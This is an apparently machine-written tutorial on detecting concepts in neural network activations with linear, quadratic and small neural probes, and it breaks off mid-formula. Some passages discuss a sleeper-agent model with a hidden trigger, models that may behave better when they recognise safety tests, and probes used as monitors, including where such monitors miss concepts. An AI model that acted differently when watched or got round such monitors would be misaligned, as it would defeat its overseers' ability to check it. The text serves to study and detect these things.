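# Detecting concepts encoded in multi-dimensional subspaces of neural network activations

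## Concepts, directions and subspaces in a network's activations

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often look for a particular concept, such as which weekday a sentence names or whether a statement is true, in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They usually look along a single direction, because this is simple and often works. But some concepts occupy a plane, a ring or a larger space, and some are encoded in a form that no weighted sum of the activations can recover. Researchers need other methods to find these kinds of concepts or to establish that a network lacks one.

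### Activations and the running total

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called an activation. We can treat an activation with d entries as a point in d-dimensional space. Here, a concept is any property of inputs that can take two or more values, and its encoding is the layout of those values in activation space.

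Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer every layer adds to the same vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out the arithmetic. The vector at a given position begins as h₀, an entry that the model looks up for the token. Each layer then makes two additions. Its attention heads compute an update from this and other positions; its multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time, computes another. Leaving aside some rescaling, the activation after layer L is

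h_L = h₀ + (all the attention updates from layers 1 to L) + (all the perceptron updates from layers 1 to L).

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. No single coordinate of the total has a special role, because one could rotate the whole space, make the matching change to the weights, and get a model that behaves identically. So there is no reason to expect "Monday" or "true" to have its own coordinate. The coordinates inside the perceptrons, called neurons, do matter, and early work tried to interpret them one at a time. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons turned out to respond to several kinds of thing at once. Directions looked more promising than single neurons as units to interpret.

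### A concept as a direction

A direction is a line through activation space, specified by a vector of length one. The simplest way to find one is to take the difference of class means. To find a direction for truth, for example, researchers run the model on a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones, record the activation at the same layer each time, average each group, and subtract the false average from the true one. The resulting vector points from "false" towards "true". They score a new activation by multiplying it by this vector entry by entry and adding up the products. A high score suggests a true statement.

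The idea is older than large language models. In 2013 researchers noticed that simple arithmetic roughly worked on word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier models learned for each word. For example, king − man + woman lands near queen, as if one fixed step led from male words to female ones. But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one set of analogies and less than 30% on a larger one.

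A linear probe instead learns its direction from labelled examples. It is a classifier that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant, and the learned weights give the direction. A common measure of a probe's performance is the AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1.0 for a perfect probe.

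*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why probe weights and a difference of means are different objects, even though both are lists of d numbers and either is easily treated as "the" direction of a concept. The difference of means describes where the concept's values lie in activation space, while the probe weights describe how to read those values off. If one axis of the space is stretched tenfold, the difference of means along that axis grows tenfold and the matching probe weight shrinks to a tenth.

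### The linear representation hypothesis

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) describe the linear representation hypothesis as historically having two parts. The first is that every concept lies along a one-dimensional line. The second is that an activation is a sparse sum of such concepts, so only a few of the many concepts a model can represent are active on any one input. The activation can then be written as x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the direction of concept i and fᵢ is its strength.

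One can accept the second part without the first. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) conceded that the company's earlier definition had conflated the two, and argued that the second part is the deeper one. The second part requires that concepts combine by addition and that a stronger presence of a concept means a longer vector. Most interpretability work can adapt if some concepts turn out to need several dimensions, but it would have to start again if concepts do not add.

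The strong form of the hypothesis covers all concepts, but Lee and colleagues list counterexamples: circles for weekdays and months, spirals for numbers, and concentric shells for token positions in a recurrent network. The weak form covers only some concepts, which makes it nearly impossible to refute, since any counterexample can be treated as a concept it doesn't cover. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. That seems right, but someone looking for a particular concept can't infer from the weak form that the hypothesis holds for that concept.

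### Superposition

A space of d dimensions can have at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a capable language model presumably needs to represent more concepts than that. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks use directions that are almost perpendicular, whose number can grow exponentially with d. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions.

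*Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated superposition by training tiny networks to compress five numbers into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five numbers were usually nonzero, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each number was zero 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs with opposite directions within each pair. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

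Superposition works as long as few concepts are active at once, as the pentagon shows. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one concept is active at strength 1, a reading along either neighbour gives 0.31 even though the neighbour is absent. Subtracting a constant and setting negative results to zero removes that error. If two concepts that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, the absent concept between them reads 0.62 while the two present ones read only 0.19 each, so the same correction fails.

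Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) quantified the trade-off in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If a layer must store m concepts, with at most k active at a time, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough when the decoding can be non-linear. If linear probes must recover every concept, on the order of k²·log m dimensions are enough, and at least about (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary. In both cases, the number of concepts can be exponential in the number of dimensions. But when the number of dimensions falls between the non-linear and linear requirements, linear probes cannot recover every concept, even though each has its own direction, as the hypothesis holds.

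The usual tool for undoing superposition without labels is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for using many directions. Each learned direction is called a dictionary feature. By July 2024 Anthropic had trained an SAE that found 13 million of these features. Each dictionary entry has one direction and one strength, so the design builds in the one-dimensional part of the hypothesis.

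### Concepts that need a plane or more

Engels and colleagues rewrote the superposition hypothesis to make room for larger concepts:

x = Σᵢ Vᵢfᵢ

Here x is the activation, a column of d numbers, and the index i runs over the concepts, of which there may be far more than d. For each concept, fᵢ is a short list of dᵢ numbers that gives the concept's value on the current input, all zeros when the concept does not apply. Vᵢ is a matrix with d rows and dᵢ columns. Its columns are directions in activation space, and the concept's subspace is the set of all points that combinations of these directions can reach. The subspaces of different concepts are nearly at right angles to one another. Each fᵢ also has to be irreducible, which means that no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or parts that never occur together. Without this condition, any two one-dimensional concepts could be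 combined and counted as a single two-dimensional concept. The older hypothesis is the special case in which every dᵢ is 1.

Researchers found the seven days of the week arranged in order around a ring in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, by grouping dictionary features that point in similar directions. A ring lies in a plane, which has two dimensions, so dᵢ = 2. In an idealised version, day k, counting Monday as 0, has the value fᵢ = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).

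Now suppose someone looks only along the first axis of that plane. Monday reads 1.00. Tuesday and Sunday both read 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday both −0.22, Thursday and Friday both −0.90. Seven days have collapsed into four values. Tilting the axis a little pulls the pairs apart, but then the days stand along the line in a scrambled order at uneven distances, and the fact that Sunday borders on Monday is gone. (A plane is still a flat piece of activation space. The ring itself, a curved shape inside it, is an example of a manifold.)

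Researchers disagree about whether such a ring is one two-dimensional feature or a set of one-dimensional features. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder to compress records of which of 10,000 words appeared in passages of Wikipedia into 1,000 dimensions. The twelve months formed a circle even though each was a separate yes-or-no input, because which months appear together follows a yearly cycle, and the network can represent words more efficiently by giving those that occur together overlapping directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues more broadly for one-dimensional "atoms". If these exist, larger SAEs should keep finding the ones that smaller SAEs found. In two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every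 larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. This is good evidence for many stable single directions, but it doesn't rule out other structures alongside them. The dispute matters less for finding a concept in practice, because on either view one direction isn't enough to identify the month.

### Dimension and readability are separate questions

"Multi-dimensional" describes how many dimensions an encoding spans, while "non-linear" means that a linear read-out does not suffice. Engels and colleagues added a footnote to their paper about this distinction after an earlier version prompted discussion of it. To test whether a linear read-out suffices, researchers compare a linear probe with a non-linear one, a classifier that can also use products of coordinates, distances, or a small neural network. A linear read-out suffices for some one-dimensional and some multi-dimensional encodings, but not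 for others of either kind.

| | A linear read-out suffices | Only a non-linear read-out works |
|---|---|---|
| **One dimension** | Sentiment of a film review: negative at one end of a line, positive at the other | "Is either member of an antipodal pair active?": yes at both ends of a line, no in the middle |
| **Two or more dimensions** | Weekday on a ring: a straight cut separates any one day from the other six | Colour of a disc in a network that plays Othello: ownership of the disc combined with whose turn it is |

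The days of the week form a ring, with each day at a corner of a heptagon. Because the heptagon is convex, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) likewise describes the set of days of the week as not one-dimensional, but Monday as a linearly separable point within it.

In the antipodal example, a linear probe can detect whether one particular member of the pair is active by using a threshold near one end of the line, but it can't separate inputs where either member is active from inputs where neither is, because the positive examples lie on both sides of the negative ones.

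Othello-GPT, the source of the last example, is a small transformer trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a linear probe for whether a square is black, white or empty reaches an accuracy of 0.745, and a non-linear probe reaches 0.892. Both figures overstate the probes' success, because a guess based on where players put their discs, ignoring all later flips, accounts for all of the linear probe's accuracy and much of the non-linear probe's. When the probes instead classify discs as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, the linear probe reaches 0.986, matching the non-linear one.

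*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains this. The network encodes ownership, and black is "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "theirs" on even ones. To recover the colour, a probe must therefore use both the owner and the turn, because the same owner means opposite colours on odd and even moves. If the turn has its own direction, the four combinations of owner and turn form a square with black at two opposite corners and white at the other two, so no straight line separates the colours. The cell of the table therefore depends on how the searcher words the concept. For the same network and discs, "colour" belongs at the bottom right and "ownership" at the top left.

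Most of the concepts that researchers have reported probably belong in the left-hand column, though much of the search for them used linear methods. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) probes language models for misconceptions and compares linear with non-linear probes. On a data set of 565 examples, the non-linear probe did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons. On a data set of 15,384 examples, it did better in all 12, by at most 0.032 on a score from 0 to 1.

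### What a missed concept costs

One goal of interpretability that Sharkey and colleagues list is monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour. This requires knowing how the model encodes the relevant concepts. If inputs with a worrying concept sit evenly at both ends of a line and harmless inputs sit in the middle, a linear probe along that line has an AUC of 0.5, and a researcher would naturally conclude that the concept is absent. Even a direction that works may not capture the whole concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, the behaviour of declining a request. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusal, but other structures that matter to it may remain unidentified. Similarly, deleting one axis of the plane that encodes the weekday would not remove all the information about it.

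Read-outs sometimes fail to find an answer that the model can still produce. In ten of the 72 combinations of model and task covered in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), two read-outs based on the model's own output layer failed to find the answer, although adding a vector to the activations steered the model to it. A small non-linear network could read the answer in five of the ten, but no decoder that the researchers tried could read it in the other five.

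## What it means to say that a model has or lacks a concept

In those last five cases, researchers could steer a model to an answer that none of their decoders could read. Whether such a model "has" the answer depends on what the word means. The claim that a model has a concept can mean at least four things:

- The concept is *readable*: a read-out, such as a linear probe, can predict its value from the activations.
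- It is *confined*: a known subspace holds everything that the read-outs can recover about it, and they recover nothing from the rest of the activation.
- It is *used*: the model's output depends on it.
- It is *available*: the model could use it after a suitable prompt or a little training.

A concept can be readable from a subspace without being confined to it. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) looked for the direction in which BERT, an older language model, encodes the gender of the person described in a short biography. Using only the direction given by a linear probe's weights, they could predict gender as accurately as from the whole activation. But when they removed that direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe still recovered much of the information. A method built for erasing concepts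 found a different direction that predicted gender equally well and left almost no information about it elsewhere in the activation. In HuBERT, a speech model, they could identify who was speaking but struggled to find a small subspace that confined this information for new speakers.

A model need not use a confined concept. After removing the erasure method's direction, the researchers could still predict each person's profession as accurately as before, so a classifier of professions can work without gender. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of a concept that a model encodes but does not use. They inserted a synthetic microscope lens into photographs of skin and ran a cancer classifier on them that had been trained without this artifact. Its early layers encoded the lens and its later layers filtered it out. Yet when the lens often appeared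 with melanoma in the test photographs, linear probes on the last two layers assigned it up to 12% of the total importance of all the concepts tested.

A model can also fail to use a concept that is available to it. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered YES every time. A linear probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for logical structures that were not in the probe's training data. Most of this information also reached the output, where the difference between the model's YES and NO scores ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, but the YES score was always higher. Putting four worked examples in the prompt shifted the scores and raised accuracy from 50%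 to 81.9%.

More capable models have similar lapses. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), on 76% of items, one Claude configuration correctly answered both factual questions needed to choose between two candidates. It still chose the wrong candidate on 19% of those items.

Conversely, a model may use a concept that no prompt can elicit. Othello-GPT outputs only moves, so it could use disc ownership to choose every move and still be unable to answer questions about it. A little training might enable it to answer, so researchers who claim that a concept is or isn't available to a model have to specify how much prompting or training they allow.

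### Why the information is almost never missing

We can almost never show that a model lacks a concept by showing that its activations contain no information about it, if the concept is a property of the input text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in standard transformer language models, different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. The activations depend smoothly on the model's weights, and for any two different prompts, the weights that give them identical activations form a set of zero volume. Randomly initialised weights fall outside this set with probability one, and training does not move them into it.

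To test this, they compared the activations of 100,000 prompts in pairs, about 5 billion comparisons, and found no matches. They also recovered prompts from activations with an algorithm that works from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed activation. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 without an error, in an average of 28 seconds each. The algorithm needs the activations at every position. The theorem implies that the last activation alone identifies the prompt, which can be true even if nobody knows an efficient way to recover the prompt from it. Coarse rounding can break the guarantee. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no matches at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits.

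A decoder with unlimited computing power could therefore recover the prompt and then compute any property of it. It could determine whether the number of letters in the prompt is prime, although the model almost certainly never computed this. It could also judge whether a statement is true by recovering the statement and looking it up in an encyclopedia. Nikolaou and colleagues correctly conclude that probes don't fail because information is missing, but the presence of that information doesn't show what the model has computed. To be useful, a claim that a model lacks a concept must specify what kind of read-out cannot recover it, and with how much data and computation.

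### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that depends on the read-out. Let X be the activation, Y the value of the concept, and V the set of predictors that we allow, such as all linear probes. For each activation x, a predictor f assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible value y. Its penalty is −log₂ f[x](y), where y is the true value. This is 0 bits if it gave the true value a probability of 1, and 1 bit if it gave it a probability of one half. Then

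H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average penalty that predictors in V can reach when they see X,

H_V(Y) = the lowest average penalty they can reach without seeing X, and

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

The last quantity is the usable information, or V-information, that X provides about Y.

In the antipodal pair from the previous section, the concept is "either member is active". Suppose that half of the inputs sit at 0 on a line, where the answer is no, and a quarter sit at each of −1 and +1, where it is yes. Without the activation, the best prediction gives each answer a probability of one half, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. A linear probe can do no better with the activation, because any slope that improves its predictions at one end worsens them at the other, so the usable information is 0. If V also includes predictors that can square the coordinate, they can answer perfectly, and the usable information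 is 1 bit.

With no limits on V, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. Processing X cannot increase its mutual information with Y, but it can increase the usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message. Someone with unlimited computing power could deduce the message's topic from the encrypted text, but an ordinary reader can learn it only after decryption.

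The layers of a language model do something similar. In the model that always answered YES, linear probes for validity had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.60 in the first few layers, but 0.95 to 0.96 from layer 16. The prompt was recoverable in principle from every layer, but the middle layers put validity into a form that a linear probe could detect.

### Probes that are too weak or too strong

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued against limiting the complexity of probes. They treated probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between an activation and a concept. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommended using the best probe one can train, however complex. But they also showed that if every sentence has a unique representation, the representation contains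 exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. On this view, there is little point in testing whether BERT's representations contain information about grammar, because we already know the answer. They acknowledged that researchers might care instead about how easily a probe can extract the information, and called for a rigorous definition of that ease.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) replied that the goal of probing is not to estimate mutual information. If we gave every sentence its own arbitrary number, that number would have the same mutual information with grammar as BERT's representation but would be far less useful. They treat the choice of V as a hypothesis about how a network encodes a concept. This seems the better view. If an ideal probe does as well on arbitrary numbers as on BERT's representations, its success is not evidence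 of what BERT has done with the sentence.

But limiting the probe too much makes it miss concepts that the model encodes in another form, as the linear probe for disc colour in Othello-GPT did. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states more generally that a probe can certify that a concept is absent only if it loses no information from the representation it reads.

If the probe is too strong, it can itself compute or memorise the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by assigning a random part of speech to each word in the vocabulary. The model they studied could not have encoded these labels, because the labels were random. Yet a small neural network trained on the model's activations predicted them with 92.8% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for real parts of speech. A linear probe was about as accurate on the real labels (97.2%)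 but much less accurate on the random ones (71.2%).

No class of probes avoids both problems in every case, so the choice should depend on the purpose of the claim. If the claim is that the next layer can pick up a concept, it makes sense to allow roughly the operations that a layer performs, which are weighted sums and a small non-linear network. If the claim is about whether someone could extract the concept with effort, the class should be as strong as that person's tools. Finding a concept with a weak probe is better evidence that it is present than finding it with a strong one. Failure to find it is better evidence of absence when the probe is strong, provided that the probe had enough training data.

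A claim that a model has a concept therefore depends on how much data the probe was given. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revised the earlier argument to account for this. In this framework, information depends on the number of labelled examples the probe is trained on. If the class of probes does not include the true relationship, this information approaches V-information as the number of examples grows. With very few examples, BERT's large representations can make predictions worse, because the probe fits chance patterns in the sample.

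### What a claim of absence must fix in advance

A claim of absence needs five things settled before anyone looks at the results:

- the definition of the concept and the rule for labelling examples
- the inputs to which the claim applies
- the layers and token positions
- the class of read-outs, including their data and computing budget
- the smallest effect that would matter

*Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) shows why these matter by comparing a language model with Cloe, a compressed version whose weights take only three values. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the correct option in four-choice exam questions, after checking that the probes could find a signal planted in synthetic data. On the final layer, the probe reached 43.76% for the original model and 26.19% for Cloe, where guessing gives 25%. They concluded that the specialist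 knowledge was substantially absent from Cloe's representation. The result supports this only for what a linear probe can read from the final layer, and an earlier layer or a non-linear encoding might still hold some of the knowledge.

A score of 26.19% is still more than three standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing, since the standard error with 14,042 test questions is about 0.37 percentage points. A slight imbalance among the correct options could explain the difference, or Cloe could retain a little knowledge. Whether to call the knowledge absent depends on whether an advantage of one percentage point matters, and it is too easy to decide this after seeing the score.

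A small sample, by contrast, can hide an effect that matters. Xu and colleagues' error bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving the bound takes four times as many examples. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) had only 18 to 41 English examples of one kind of recall failure, and its probes mostly failed to distinguish that kind from another. The paper rightly calls the question "underpowered, not settled negative".

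### An example: "the model has no concept of being tested"

The claim that a model recognises safety tests matters because such a model might behave better during them than in ordinary use. But the claim can't be tested as it stands, because a model computes the same activations whenever it receives the same text. If an evaluator and an ordinary user send identical prompts, no read-out can distinguish them. The concept therefore has to be a property of the text, such as "this prompt contains evidence that its purpose is to measure the model". This differs from "this prompt comes from a benchmark", because a student might paste in a benchmark question for help with homework.

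The choice of inputs can greatly change the result. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a linear probe in the usual way, with benchmark questions as examples of tests and chatbot requests as examples of ordinary use. When a language model rewrote the chatbot requests in a benchmark format, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. A second probe, trained on examples of tests and ordinary use in both formats, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests. The second probe may also have learned something other than testing, because its informal "tests" were opening lines from a data set of dialogues.

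Another approach is to match the prompts closely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style, length and topic, which differ only in wording that suggests a test or ordinary use. This removes the problem of format, but if the concept isn't found with these pairs, the model might still recognise tests from subtler clues.

The choice of token positions needs the same care. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) derives a direction from activations on answer tokens but scores each prompt by averaging over the prompt's own tokens. The paper warns that a positive score therefore does not simply mean "more like a test".

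With these choices made, the vague claim becomes four testable ones. The limits in the table are values that the researcher sets beforehand.

| Sense of "has" | Testable claim of absence |
|---|---|
| Readable | At the last prompt token of every layer, neither linear probes nor small neural networks trained on a stated number of examples distinguish tests from ordinary prompts in new formats with an AUC above the limit. |
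| Confined | After researchers remove a given subspace, the same kinds of probe, trained again, cannot make the distinction from what remains. |
| Used | Changing whether a prompt appears to be a test, or changing the matching activations directly, does not shift the rate of refusals by more than the limit. |
| Available | Neither a direct question with a few worked examples nor a stated amount of training lets the model identify tests with an accuracy above the limit. |

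The answers can differ from row to row. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of whether 37 open models recognised tests, acted on this or encoded it. Only one of 15 correlations between measures was significant. Some rewritten prompts pushed the models' behaviour below chance, while probes still had an AUC above 0.98. Given Devbunova's results, such a high score might partly reflect format.

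A change in behaviour can also mislead. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0% on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the researchers added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when they added that the situation was real. The drop to 13.2% therefore might not mean that the models behave better when they know they are being tested.

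## Looking for a concept with probes trained on labelled examples

To find out whether a concept can be read from a network's activations, researchers record activations for inputs where they know the concept's value, train a probe on some of them and test it on the rest. They normally start with the simplest probe and try more flexible ones if it fails. A flexible probe can detect concepts encoded in more kinds of shapes, but it needs more examples, and its success is weaker evidence about the model.

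The table compares four kinds of probe on activations with 4,096 entries, a common size for language models with seven or eight billion parameters. In the formulas, x is the activation, and the probe classifies the concept as present when the score is above a threshold.

| Probe | Score | Classes it can tell apart | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (m₁ − m₀)ᵀx | Classes with different averages, m₁ and m₀ | 4,097 |
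| Logistic regression | wᵀx + b | Classes on opposite sides of a flat boundary | 4,097 |
| Full quadratic | xᵀAx + wᵀx + b | Also inside from outside, middle from ends, and "same" from "different" | 8,394,753 |
| Neural network with 100 hidden units | Weighted sum of 100 units, each of which outputs zero on one side of its own flat boundary | Most shapes, given enough units and examples | 409,801 |

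### Probes with a flat boundary

A difference of means requires only two averages, so it can work with very little data. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally until its prompt contains a trigger and then follows a harmful policy. Researchers gave the model pairs of texts in which an assistant answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The difference of means between the two answers distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it, with an AUC above 0.99, although none of the pairs contained the trigger. The researchers thought the two groups of prompts were so far apart that many directions would have separated them, so this was probably an easy case.

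Logistic regression converts its score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(wᵀx + b)), and adjusts w and b to maximize the probability of the true labels. Its boundary is also flat, but can be angled to separate the classes better. Suppose two classes differ equally along two axes, but one axis also varies a lot for unrelated reasons. The difference of means weights both axes equally, while logistic regression puts most of the weight on the axis that varies less.

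Fitting the angle takes more data. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any 4,097 points into any two groups, so a perfect score on a few thousand training examples doesn't show that the probe has found the concept. Researchers therefore penalise large weights and judge the probe only on examples it was not trained on.

A probe with a flat boundary can still detect some concepts in an encoding with several dimensions. In the idealised weekday ring, the days are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1. To detect "Saturday or Sunday", we can project each day onto the direction halfway between those two. Saturday and Sunday both score 0.90, and the next highest, Friday and Monday, score 0.22, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the weekend from the other days.

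No straight line can separate Monday and Thursday from the other five days. The segment joining Monday and Thursday crosses the segment joining Tuesday and Saturday. If a line had Monday and Thursday on one side and Tuesday and Saturday on the other, each segment would lie entirely on one side, and the crossing point would have to be on both. If all seven days are equally common, the best direction in the plane gives an AUC of only 0.6. In general, a straight line can separate a set of days from the rest only if the days are consecutive on the ring.

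In a real model, a linear probe trained on the whole activation might still detect "Monday or Thursday". The activations for the seven days probably differ in more than their position on the ring, and if they span six dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any group of days from the rest. To learn what the ring itself encodes, researchers therefore have to train the probe on the ring's plane alone.

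### Quadratic probes

A quadratic probe can also multiply coordinates with each other, because the matrix A in its score holds a weight for every pair of coordinates, including each coordinate paired with itself. This lets it detect "Monday or Thursday". Let u be the projection onto the direction halfway between those two days. Monday and Thursday both have u = 0.22, Tuesday and Wednesday have 0.90, and the other three days have −0.62 or less. So (u − 0.22)² is zero for Monday and Thursday and at least 0.46 for every other day.

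Quadratic probes also fail on some questions. In one trip around the ring, the answer to "Saturday or Sunday?" switches between yes and no twice, the answer to "Monday or Thursday?" four times, and the answer to "Monday, Wednesday or Friday?" six times. On a circle, a polynomial of degree n can change sign at most 2n times. A linear probe can therefore handle two switches and a quadratic probe can handle four, but six require a cubic probe. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, confirmed this pattern with labels that alternate around a circle. For every degree N from 2 to 8, they built a task on which probes of degree N scored 0.985 to 0.995 and probes of degree N − 1 did no better than chance.

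Lee and Kondor also gave a reason to try polynomials before other non-linear probes. Two models with identical outputs can have final-layer activations that differ by a stretch, rotation or shift, and a family of probes should be able to detect the same concepts in both. They proved that, among families of scores built by adding up a fixed, finite set of functions, only the polynomials up to a given degree meet this requirement. The proof covers the last layer, and they note that the middle layers may have different symmetries.

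Quadratic probes are difficult to fit because they have so many coefficients. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, the matrix A has about 8.4 million distinct entries, far more than the number of examples in most data sets. Researchers usually reduce the number of dimensions first with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most and keeps the first few. With 16 directions, a quadratic probe has only 153 coefficients.

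But PCA ignores the labels, so it may discard the concept. Lee and Kondor simulated two networks that shared eight relevant dimensions and tried to transfer probes between them. With a PCA projection, accuracy was 0.996 when nothing else varied and 0.573 after they added 56 dimensions of irrelevant variation. Researchers often vary the number of components as a precaution. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tried six settings from 4 to 64, and peak accuracy for each concept varied by no more than five percentage points. This shows that the results did not depend much on the choice of 16 components, but a concept that lies outside the first 64 would be missing at every setting.

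Another option is to keep all the dimensions and restrict A. A probe can learn two directions, multiply the projections onto them, and add an ordinary linear score, which takes about 12,300 parameters instead of 8.4 million. Lee and Kondor tested this kind of probe on whether a subject and a verb agree in number. Agreement depends on whether the two words have the same number or different ones, so it depends on a product. They first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to both words, which gave 60 scores per pair. On the largest of three small language models, a linear probe on these scores had an AUC of 0.755, a full quadratic probe 0.872, and a single-product probe 0.955. The full quadratic probe overfitted even in 60 dimensions, with an AUC of at least 0.995 on its training data. Probes trained directly on the activations scored 20 to 32 points lower than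 the single-product probe.

Products are also useful for monitoring. In the same paper, a "policy mismatch" means that a model either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Given one score for the prompt's risk and another for refusal, a linear probe detected mismatches with an AUC of 0.906, and the probe with a single product reached 0.976. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) proposes training one high-degree polynomial as a monitor and choosing at run time how many of its terms to compute, starting with those that form an ordinary linear probe.

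### Small neural networks

Each hidden unit of a small neural network computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and outputs zero if the result is negative. By adding the outputs of several units, the network can enclose regions that no quadratic formula fits. Three units are enough to detect "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because a straight line can separate any single day from the others and each unit can handle one day.

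The network in the table has about a twentieth as many parameters as the full quadratic probe, but it can represent more complicated boundaries. Parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to how easily a probe will fit chance patterns, so it is better to measure this directly, as described below. Researchers also tend to use far more hidden units than they need. Hewitt and Liang reduced a probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, and the probe's accuracy at identifying parts of speech fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%.

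Even a small network can do worse than a linear probe when there is little data, as happened in the misconception study, which had 565 examples. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* warns that this result doesn't rule out non-linear structure that a larger probe or more data could reveal.

### A worked example: the hidden "country" property

BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, set a public challenge in 2026 that shows how these probes work together. *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* provided a small text classifier that predicts eight yes-or-no properties of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or is phrased as a question. At one layer, the network encodes seven of these properties along single directions. Entrants had to identify which property was the exception and explain the geometry of its encoding.

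The network converts the text into 384 numbers with a standard sentence encoder, then passes them through several more layers. One entrant trained a linear probe and a small neural-network probe for each property on the activations of the 64-unit layer. For seven properties, both probes had AUCs of at least 0.995. For "country", which is whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the neural-network probe 0.987. So the layer encodes "country", but not in a way that a linear probe can detect.

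The entrant then tested possible explanations, starting with the simplest, that "country" was a logical combination of two other properties, such as "food or person but not both". The best of 63 combinations matched the country labels 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. The entrant also tested whether the texts that mention a country clustered around a single point, but assigning each text to the class with the nearer average was right only 49.5% of the time. Texts that mention a country did have shorter activation vectors, and length alone predicted the label better, with an AUC of 0.79. Distance from some centre evidently mattered, but not equally in every direction.

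This suggested a quadratic probe. The entrant reduced the activations to eight principal components, which left 45 coefficients to fit, and the AUC rose to 0.973. With two components the AUC was 0.86, and with about twelve it levelled off at 0.99.

A quadratic probe has the advantage that we can read the geometry from its coefficients. Any symmetric matrix A can be rewritten as a sum of squares:

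xᵀAx = λ₁(q₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(q₂ᵀx)² + …

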